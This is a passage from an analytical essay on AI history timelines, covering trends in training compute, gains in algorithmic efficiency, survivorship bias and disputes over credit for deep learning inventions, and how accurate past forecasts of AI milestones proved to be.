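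Sevilla and colleagues also looked only at systems that had set a new record for compute. For 2016 to 2022, they found a doubling time of 7.5 months when they excluded AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. When they included the two systems, the doubling time was 8.5 months in their results table but about a year in their text. Excluding them raised the number of record-setting systems from seven to nine, because some later systems then counted as records.

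Their own explanation is that a separate group of "large-scale" systems appeared in late 2015, when big companies began to spend far more on single projects. Compute doubled about every ten months in this group, while in the remaining systems it went on doubling every five to six months. They admit that they first chose the group's members intuitively and then set a statistical threshold that would select them, based on how far a system's compute was above the average for its time. Lowering the threshold enlarged the group from 20 systems to 32 but lengthened its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. So the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold, but this doesn't show that there were two separate trends, because one trend with a few very expensive projects would look similar.

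The data are least informative about games. For 13 game-playing systems, the estimated doubling time of compute is 4.5 months, but the 95% range includes both very slow growth and a decline. The trends for image and language systems are much clearer, with doubling times of 6.0 and 4.8 months. A timeline made up mostly of game victories would therefore be a poor basis for claims about growth in compute.

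### Important results that needed little compute

OpenAI's rule excluded important results that used little compute. OpenAI listed six of them in an appendix and noted that they did not affect its analysis.

| Result | Year | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, which turns words into lists of numbers | 2013 | under 0.00045 |
| Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and generate data | 2013 | under 0.0000055 |
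| Generative adversarial networks | 2014 | under 0.006 |
| Attention for translation | 2014 | 0.018 |
| Adam, a widely used rule for updating weights | 2014 | under 0.0007 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 0.089 |

The transformer appeared almost five years after AlexNet and used about 16 times as much compute. A trend based on these two systems alone has a doubling time of about 14 months. AlphaGo Zero appeared four months after the transformer and used some 18,000 times as much compute, and a trend from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero has a doubling time of 3.4 months. All three systems are famous milestones. OpenAI's rule was reasonable for finding out how much compute the most demanding systems used, but the result is of little use for estimating how much compute an important idea requires.

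OpenAI did not apply the rule strictly either. Its main list includes DQN, which it estimates used about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. Sevilla and colleagues excluded from their trends a few systems that used unusually little compute, often ones in new areas such as poker. Both analyses lean towards systems that used a lot of compute.

### Why AI winters barely show

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems, going back to 1959. The compute used to train these systems doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 21 months for 1952 to 2010. They found that the slope steepened at the start of the deep learning era, without a sudden jump, and that starting the new trend in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changed it.

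Historians often describe AI before 2012 as a series of booms and "winters", in which funding and interest collapsed. OpenAI found that the winters had only a small effect on the compute used to train systems. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) studied papers, patents and benchmark results instead, and the winters of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 did not stand out in those data either.

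This is weak evidence that the winters did little harm. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems for almost six decades, and OpenAI's estimates for the older ones could be wrong by a factor of ten. Douglas and Verstyuk's data have only one value per decade before 2000, so a six-year slump could easily fall between two data points and go unseen. A list of milestones also includes only projects that went ahead. If a winter cancelled half of all projects and the rest used the computers available, compute per system would keep rising with Moore's law.

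### How much progress came from better methods?

A system can improve by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. OpenAI's Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured efficiency by holding performance fixed. They found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have cut the cost of a given computation by a factor of 11.

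In the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, compute doubled about 18 times, while efficiency would have doubled about four times at Hernandez and Brown's rate. By this rough comparison, compute accounts for over four-fifths of the combined doublings. But their rate is for image recognition and may not apply to Go. It also measures only reductions in the compute needed to do what AlexNet could already do. Hernandez and Brown think that creating a new ability usually takes more conceptual progress than reducing the compute it needs.

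They found faster gains in other tasks over shorter periods:

- The transformer beat an LSTM translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.
- AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with 8 times less, after one year.
- OpenAI's second *Dota 2* network, called Rerun, surpassed OpenAI Five with 5 times less, after three months.

The last figure would mean a 625-fold gain per year if it continued, which is not realistic. Much of the saving probably came from training on the final version of the game from the start.

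Estimates based on more data suggest faster efficiency gains than Hernandez and Brown's, but they are very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of 9 months for ImageNet, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months, and a halving time of 8.4 months for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that the language-model study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from the separate changes would give 21.7, so the savings evidently overlap.

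The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. To reach a better level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute instead of about 8. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gains were:

| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes considered | 2.6 times |
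| **Total** | **about 3,360 times** |

If this is right, most of the gain in efficiency came from one invention, the transformer, which OpenAI's compute study had put in its appendix of low-compute results. But the table extrapolates a long way, from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations to budgets of about 10²², according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think better data or many small inventions they did not test could explain the gap.

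Their results also imply that a measured rate of progress depends on which older system is the baseline, even when the design being measured doesn't change. Suppose a company keeps the same modern transformer design and only trains it with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when compared with an earlier transformer.

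Better data may matter more than better network designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined network designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, much less than the 44 expected from multiplying the two. The models were small and the tests fairly easy, and Patel and Han point out that many design changes were meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in small models. Still, a list that includes only trained models, such as Epoch AI's, has no entries for improvements in text collections.

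The choice of models can also change whether a timeline shows progress coming mainly from compute or from better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. But among the smallest models from major developers to reach a modest fixed score, better methods cut the compute needed 50-fold.

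Estimates of recent efficiency gains differ just as widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considered only the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and estimated gains of 16 to 60 times a year. The estimate from the 231 older language models was about 3 times a year. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

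### The compute trend in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend is based on models that were among the top five in compute when they appeared. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5.3 months for 47 leading models from 2010 to 2024, but it uses Epoch AI's data, so it does not independently confirm the result.

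A longer period makes the result less sensitive to a single system. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a billion times as many as AlexNet used just under 13 years earlier, which again corresponds to a doubling time of about 5.2 months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months throughout, the largest system of mid-2025 would have used about 43,000 times as much as Grok 4. The ten-month trend for large-scale systems would have led to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations by then, a thirty-fifth of Grok 4's total.

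Growth in training compute may have slowed recently. Epoch AI's February 2026 article on software progress says AI had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In mid-2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 still had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. But companies often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs may be missing from the data.

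## Who gets the credit, and what do timelines leave out?

People who compile a timeline long after the events know which approach won, so they look for earlier work that led to it and pass over methods that seemed just as promising at the time. This is called survivorship bias. Suppose researchers in 1997 were pursuing ten approaches, each with three important results. If one approach later takes over the field, a history written in 2025 may keep its three results and drop most of the other 27. Those three then look like a direct path to the present, although nobody in 1997 knew which approach would succeed.

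### A list written in 2005

A machine learning researcher making a list in 2005 would probably have given neural networks little space. Boosting and graphical models were popular then, as were support vector machines. Boosting trains a simple classifier, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, trains another, and then combines all the classifiers' predictions by vote. A graphical model is a diagram of quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with links between those that directly affect each other. A program can use it to calculate how likely each disease is, given the symptoms.

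A plausible list might have included these entries:

| Year | Entry | Reason to include it in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Judea Pearl's book on Bayesian networks | It laid the groundwork for graphical models |
| 1995 | Support vector machines | They classified text and images accurately |
| 1997 | AdaBoost | It made boosting practical, and its inventors won the Gödel Prize in 2003 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | It beat the world chess champion |
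| 1998 | PageRank | Google used it to rank web pages |
| 2001 | Viola–Jones face detector | It used boosting to find faces in real time |

A vote from 2006 supports part of this guess. *Top 10 algorithms in data mining* (Wu, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) describes how conference organisers asked prize-winning researchers to nominate up to ten algorithms each. The organisers removed any with fewer than 50 citations, which left 18. Committee members from three conferences then voted for a top ten, and the 145 people at a panel session chose the same ten. The top ten included support vector machines, AdaBoost and PageRank, but none of the 18 candidates was a neural network. Data mining deals largely with records such as purchases, so the vote is weaker evidence of opinion about images and speech.

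Textbooks gave neural networks a modest place. Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) had one chapter on them out of 14, and the publisher's description emphasised graphical models. In February 2012, months before AlexNet's win, the draft contents of Murphy's *Machine Learning* (2012) had 36 pages on kernels, the mathematical technique behind support vector machines, and 38 on an introduction to graphical models. The finished book had only a short chapter on deep learning, at the end.

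Timelines can be biased even without hindsight, as a chronology from the period shows. Buchanan's *Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* includes TD-Gammon and Deep Blue. As one would expect, it omits LSTM and LeCun's digit reader, but it also omits support vector machines and boosting. Its three entries for 2000 are all about robots: toy pets, a robot face that expressed emotions, and a vehicle that looked for meteorites in Antarctica.

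### Did persistence pay?

Survivorship bias also affects the lessons people draw from history. Silicon Republic's *‘Nobel prize of computing’ reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution* (2019) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery, in giving Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun the 2018 Turing Award, placed them in a small group who stayed committed to deep learning when many of their peers doubted it. But researchers who stay committed to an idea that never works don't receive prizes, so we can't tell from the winners' stories how often persistence succeeds.

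Bao and colleagues provide broader evidence, because their sample includes people whose approach lost. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences until 2022. Software scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the meaning of their new titles and abstracts with that of their earlier ones. The average score was 41. The study measured a paper's impact by its citation percentile among papers from the same conference and year.

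The analysis mostly compares researchers with themselves in other years, so lasting differences in ability can't explain the results. It also accounts for their recent success and their collaborators. Before 2013, persistence, or how close researchers stayed to their old work, had no clear relationship with impact. Afterwards, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in impact per paper, but also with about 0.28 more papers a year.

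The effect on impact is small, and the study doesn't establish cause and effect. All the measured factors together explain only about 3% of the variation in impact that remains after allowing for the researcher and the year. Working on a topic that was going out of fashion accounts for about a fifth of the penalty. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers. The more persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in impact was only about one percentile point and could have been due to chance.

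Most of the field took about a decade to make the change that timelines mark with a single date for AlexNet. In the study, the penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to 2.8 percentile points per ten points of persistence by 2022. Bao and colleagues took 2013 as the start of the shift because of AlexNet, but they also estimated the penalty separately for each year, so the delay doesn't come from that choice. The topics at ICML and NeurIPS also moved gradually towards those of ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013. Many researchers seem to have adapted by working with new people, since the share of first-time co-authors rose after 2013.

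These results are compatible with the Turing Award winners' success. Persistence has fewer drawbacks for people who already work on the approach that wins. In Bao and colleagues' data, researchers whose earlier papers were closer to deep learning published more after 2013 and had less need to change direction.

### Who invented what?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, the co-inventor of LSTM, has argued for years that histories of deep learning credit the wrong people. One dispute began when Honda gave Hinton its 2019 prize and listed backpropagation among the technologies he had created. Synced (2020) reports that Schmidhuber responded with a 6,300-word critique of six attributions in Honda's announcement that he called false or misleading. He pointed out that Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, had published the efficient method for computing gradients used in backpropagation in 1970.

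Hinton replied on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said David Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and that he and his co-authors failed to cite those people in their first publication because they didn't know of them. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn useful internal representations, and said this made it popular. Analytics India Magazine reports that he also criticised Schmidhuber's conduct and thought it unwise to debate him publicly.

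The two largely agree on the facts. Linnainmaa described the calculation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks over the following decade, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated its value in 1986. Honda's wording merged these steps. Buchanan's much simpler chronology had avoided the error by crediting Werbos's 1974 work and dating the method's wide use to the mid-1980s.

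Convolutional networks have a similar history. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1979 alternated layers that detected features with layers that tolerated small movements, but it didn't learn by backpropagation. In 1987 Alexander Waibel combined shared weights with backpropagation for speech, and in 1988 Wei Zhang and colleagues in Japan did so for images of letters. LeCun's group followed in 1989 with its zip-code network. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton mention the neocognitron and the speech network in their 2015 review in *Nature*, and note that the neocognitron had no comparable supervised training. In 2016 LeCun accused Schmidhuber in the *New York Times* of repeatedly claiming credit he didn't deserve.

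The dispute over residual networks is closer, because only seven months separate the two publications. In May 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber introduced highway networks, whose layers mix their input with a newly computed value:

```
highway network:    y = t · H(x) + (1 − t) · x
residual network:   y = F(x) + x
```

The gate t is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input. If x is 5, H(x) is 7 and t is 0.1, the output is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2. A residual network gets the same result by adding 0.2 to 5. Schmidhuber regards ResNet as a highway network with its gates fixed open, and in 2025 he traced the idea back to Hochreiter's 1991 thesis. The ResNet paper treats highway networks as concurrent work. It argues that their gates require extra weights and can shut off the skip connection, and that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy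 with more than 100 layers. Schmidhuber has a good claim to the idea of carrying the input forward through many layers. ResNet simplified the idea and showed on ImageNet how well it worked, and most timelines record that result under 2015.

The largest dispute is over the 2018 Turing Award. ACM (2019) honoured Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) announced a long report on the award and asked other researchers for corrections. He argues that ACM credited the three with advances that depended on other people's work. Translation is a reasonable example. Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019) lists translation systems among the advances their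 work led to, although Facebook's own translations relied on LSTM in 2017. But those systems also used backpropagation and attention, to which the winners or their groups had contributed.

Schmidhuber argues in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that anyone who reinvents a known idea must at least say so after learning of the earlier work. This rule is sensible, though no short review can cite every predecessor. His main example is Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a working method for training networks with many layers in the Soviet Union in 1965. The *Nature* review doesn't mention him. Some of Schmidhuber's corrections favour his own laboratory, but others credit Ivakhnenko, Linnainmaa and Fukushima, who had no connection with it.

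Much of the disagreement is about whether credit should go to whoever first published an idea or to whoever made it useful, who could be different people. ACM's wording better fits credit for making an idea useful, while words such as "invented" or "father of" suggest credit for publishing it first.

### What recent prizes selected

| Award | Recipients | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 | John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton | Foundations of machine learning with neural networks |
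| Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 2024 (half) | Demis Hassabis and John Jumper | Predicting protein structures with DeepMind's AlphaFold |
| Turing Award for 2024, announced in March 2025 | Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton | Foundations of reinforcement learning |
| Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Bill Dally, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li | Modern machine learning |
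| Sejnowski-Hinton Prize, 2025 | Timothy Lillicrap, Daniel Cownden, Douglas Tweed and Colin Akerman | Learning with random feedback weights |

Prizes go to people, while timelines mostly list systems, so the two can give different impressions of the same history. Barto and Sutton developed the temporal-difference learning that TD-Gammon used, but timelines usually name the program. The physics prize recognised Hopfield's memory network of 1982 and Hinton's Boltzmann machine of the mid-1980s, a network that learns the probabilities of patterns in its data. Both appear in timelines less often than AlexNet. The Boltzmann machine did lead to one of the usual milestones, the deep belief networks of 2006, which used a simplified version of it for each layer.

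At most three people can share a Nobel Prize in science. Hinton developed the Boltzmann machine with Terrence Sejnowski, who didn't share Hinton's Nobel. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton called the award recognition for a large community and acknowledged Sejnowski, Rumelhart and his own students. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, saw the argument over the prize as a sign of a deeper problem in how society rewards innovation.

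Hopfield's share was controversial too. In an email exchange headed *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg pointed to work he had published before a 1984 paper by Hopfield. The physicist Sara Solla objected that Grossberg was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, which had 27,946 citations. The earlier date is relevant to who came first, but the citation count isn't, because it measures influence, and a famous paper may attract citations that would otherwise have gone to its predecessors. Schmidhuber also points to Shun-Ichi Amari, who published a similar network in 1972.

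The 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize went to a 2016 paper that set no famous record and that few timelines would include. As NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025) explains, researchers have long wondered how the brain could learn when each connection has access only to local signals. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, and a brain has no obvious way to do this. The 2016 paper showed that fixed random weights on the return path can work, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful.

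### The work behind a named system

The Queen Elizabeth Prize is unusual in honouring a dataset and hardware as well as algorithms. Li led the creation of the ImageNet dataset, Huang runs the chip company Nvidia, and Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist. The prize still covers only a small part of the work that timelines leave out.

**Labelling.** The 2009 paper on ImageNet has six authors, but Li said in a 2015 TED talk that almost 50,000 online workers in 167 countries had helped to sort and label nearly a billion candidate images. Kotaro Hara and colleagues later studied 2,676 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform used for ImageNet, and found median earnings of about $2 an hour, though their study wasn't specifically about ImageNet. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) sees the exploitation of such workers as one consequence of trying to build general learning systems from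 ever more data.

**Software.** Krizhevsky wrote fast code for running convolutional networks on graphics processors and released it to other researchers. In 2013 Yangqing Jia, then at Berkeley, released Caffe, a free program that let people train and run networks like AlexNet without writing such code themselves. Such software helps explain how so many groups could adopt the approach within a year or two. The Computer History Museum in California published AlexNet's original code in March 2025, so historians can now examine it.

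**Hardware.** In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available computers and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hinton's capsule networks, which replace single units with small groups, may have lost out this way. They need many small, irregular calculations, and in 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described how poorly these ran on chips and software designed for a few large, standard operations. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, since capsule networks might have done worse than their rivals even on ideal hardware. Still, Hooker's argument is a reason to doubt that the methods in a timeline were the best ideas of their day.

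**Negative results.** In 2015 Klaus Greff and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested eight variants of LSTM on speech, handwriting and music. After 5,400 training runs, which took about 15 years of processor time, they found that none was significantly better than the standard design. This finding was useful to anyone choosing a network, but a list of records would leave it out.

**Abandoned projects.** In 1982 Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. It ended a decade later, having cost about $400 million and found little commercial use. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, name it and the United States' Strategic Computing Initiative as two failed programmes of the 1980s. Buchanan's chronology omits both, but includes a 1966 report that ended much research on machine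 translation.

Ballatore and Natale also object to dividing AI's history into successful periods and winters. Even in the optimistic 1960s, popular science magazines published sceptical articles alongside enthusiastic ones. They argue that this constant controversy helped keep the idea of a thinking machine alive. Their argument may explain AI's ability to attract attention better than the success of particular programs, but it is a good reason not to treat doubt and failure as interruptions.

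### Why simple lists are still useful

Timelines also group different systems together. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that putting chess programs, translation and protein folding under one name creates the illusion of a single flexible learner. This is a fair criticism of timelines that place Deep Blue next to AlexNet, because the two systems share almost no methods. It applies less well to later milestones such as ResNet, AlphaGo Zero and the transformer, which all use skip connections. A general-purpose language model of 2026 can also translate, write programs and attempt games, whereas Deep Blue was built only to play chess.

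A list is useful to beginners partly because it leaves things out. Buchanan compiled his chronology for introductory AI classes, where students need a rough order of events before they can follow an argument about who came first. A student who knows that backpropagation became popular in the 1980s and that AlexNet won in 2012 can ask what happened in between.

Lists are also easy to check, since each entry ties a name to a date. Buchanan's chronology puts Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1950, but Bender says they first appeared in "Runaround", a story from 1942. A reader can correct such a mistake in minutes. A story about a few believers who defied the experts is much harder to check, because the reader would need to know how many others did the same and were wrong.

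## Could anyone have predicted later progress from these milestones?

People have used AI's milestones to make three kinds of forecast. They have predicted ability at other tasks from a win at one, the date of the next milestone from the dates of earlier ones, and general intelligence (the ability to do most of the mental work that people can do) from a growing list of wins. Some of these forecasts came true, but bad reasoning can still lead to a correct forecast, so the reasoning needs to be checked separately from the outcome.

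### From one task to others

1. A program does a task as well as an expert.
2. People who can do that task can usually do related ones too.
3. Therefore the program can do the related tasks, or soon will.

Brooks (2017), a roboticist, points out that this reasoning works well for people. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but not answer such questions. A good human player can also adapt to a small change in the rules of a game, but Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not. The second premise is therefore true of people but does not apply to programs.

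A more cautious version is that each win is a step towards wider ability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing brings the monkey closer to the moon but can never get it there.

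Mitchell gives Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as examples of programs that people described as such steps. The first two led to little outside their own fields, and Watson's medical products disappointed. But GPT-3's successors, which share its basic design, can do far more kinds of work than it could. Dreyfus was right that an early success doesn't show that more progress will follow, but it doesn't rule that out either.

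The finished programs mostly could not do other tasks, but researchers often reused the methods behind them.

| Program | What it could do outside its task | What later systems shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Nothing | Alpha-beta search, which was already old |
| ResNet | Recognise other kinds of image after more training | Skip connections |
| AlphaGo Zero | Nothing | Learning from its own search, as in AlphaZero |
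| OpenAI Five | Nothing | Proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI also used to train ChatGPT |
| GPT-2 | Several language tasks without extra training | The transformer design and next-word prediction, on a much larger scale |

### The bitter lesson and a shared way of learning

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the same history follows a consistent pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the general methods are search and learning. If Sutton is right, the wins do amount to cumulative progress, because the same methods produced them and computation keeps getting cheaper.

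The examples fit the pattern only roughly. Deep Blue searched on a huge scale, but people also set most of its 8,000 features by hand. AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Sutton accepts that image networks still have some built-in knowledge, such as convolution. General methods had already won in all four fields, so the examples can't show how often such methods fail.

The lesson also gives no dates and doesn't identify the next successful method. Sutton, who wrote it, and many of its admirers draw opposite forecasts from it. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel asked whether large language models were an example of the lesson. Many of their developers think so. Sutton was doubtful, because the models use massive computation but also absorb much human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replied that language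 models could be the starting point for such learning, and that one had already won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, while a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, offers a more specific reason why success spread. He argues that very different systems depend on supervised learning, in a broad sense that doesn't require people to supply the answers. They differ mainly in where the target for each guess comes from:

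| Task | What the network predicts | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | The label | A person |
| Using language | A missing word | The text itself |
| Generating images | The random noise in a spoiled picture | The program that added the noise |
| Playing games | The final result | A later prediction, as in TD-Gammon |

Rothschild thinks faster chips and more data would have achieved little if researchers had not found ways to turn these problems into prediction. But he adds that although any problem can supply some kind of feedback, training works only if the feedback is precise enough. For instance, networks that observe moving objects still do not recover Newton's laws. Successful systems share this way of learning, but they also need suitable designs, such as convolution for images and attention for text.

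Rothschild writes about human learning, but his argument suggests a better way to infer progress on one task from a win at another. The win is evidence if researchers can obtain plenty of reliable training targets for the second task and have a network design that suits it. Both conditions held for text, because the web supplied trillions of words and the transformer could learn from them. They held less well for cancer treatment, where the right answer may take years to emerge. A forecaster in 2012 could have asked whether text met these conditions, but would not have known that the transformer was coming.

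### From past dates to the next one

1. AI has reached milestones at a certain pace.
2. The pace will continue, and the next milestone is no harder than the trend implies.
3. Therefore AI will reach it by a certain date.

Brooks used the iPod to show how a smooth trend can mislead. The storage of a $400 model doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth stopped once the device could hold a person's whole music collection. Brooks argued that AI had even less basis for extrapolation, because nothing like the steady shrinking of transistors was driving its progress. He called the success of deep learning an isolated event that nobody had predicted.

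Extrapolation can still work over a short period on a continuous measure. In May 2016 Brundage forecast that the median score on Atari games would reach around 190–250% of human level by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers that autumn reported scores near the bottom and the top of that range.

Forecasts of victories over champions have been less reliable. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions. Chess took 40 years, and the theorem took almost as long. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. A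 far more famous result followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

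Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). This is reasonable as a judgement of what computers would eventually do, but each prediction included a deadline, and the one about chess took four times as long to come true as he had predicted.

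Experts had mixed success in predicting progress at Go. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, thought a machine could reach champion level within ten years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program introduced Monte Carlo tree search, guessed "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like to make predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure that year in his book *Superintelligence*, assuming programs would keep gaining about one amateur rank a year.

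| Forecast | Year made | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess | 1957 | By 1967 | 1997, 30 years late |
| Hsu, Go | 2007 | By 2017 | 2016, within the deadline |
| Yamashita, Go | 2011 | By 2015 | 2016, one year late |
| Coulom, Go | 2014 | About 2024 | 2016, eight years early |
| Bostrom, Go | 2014 | About 2024 | 2016, eight years early |

The two forecasts from 2014 were the least accurate for Go, even though forecasters had the most data by then. Bostrom's reasoning would have been sound if the trend had continued, but convolutional networks and DeepMind's investment changed the trend.

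### How well did the experts of 2016 do?

A larger test comes from a survey of 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked them when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Levermore (2023) checked which tasks publicly known systems had managed by February 2023. He allowed a year for a laboratory to build each system, so a task was due if the median researcher had given it an even chance within 5½ years. His table gives the following counts:

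| Result by February 2023 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Done early | 6 | Transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions |
| Due and done | 4 | Winning at poker, answering simple factual questions |
| Due but not done | 4 | *StarCraft*, *Angry Birds*, half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, folding laundry |
| Not due and not done | 18 | Winning a top mathematics contest, writing a bestseller |

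Three of the four late tasks were games, while most of the early ones involved language, speech or programming. In this survey, at least, researchers were too optimistic about games, the kind of task that dominated the timelines. One reason may be that laboratories lost interest in games. Researchers predicted what a well-funded laboratory could do if it tried, while Levermore counted what laboratories had done.

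Some of the verdicts are debatable. Levermore counted beating professional testers at every Atari game as not done, but AI Impacts' *Atari early* judged that it was probably feasible already, years before the median date of 2026. If so, seven tasks came early. Poker could be moved from done to not done. In early 2016, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* said that computers would struggle for a while to win at ten-player tables. Pluribus beat professionals three years later, but at six-player tables and not in the World Series of Poker, which was the survey's test.

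Levermore also gave the experts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave each event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their predicted waits had been multiplied by 1.5 (0.27) or divided by 1.5 (0.29), so the overall pace of progress they predicted was about right.

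The experts' score is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that were achieved, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew that share in advance. The six early tasks account for about 70% of the experts' total error.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the median. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the answers about *StarCraft* from 12 researchers in the 2016 survey. Their estimates of the time until AI would have an even chance of success ranged from 2 to 60 years, with a median of 5.

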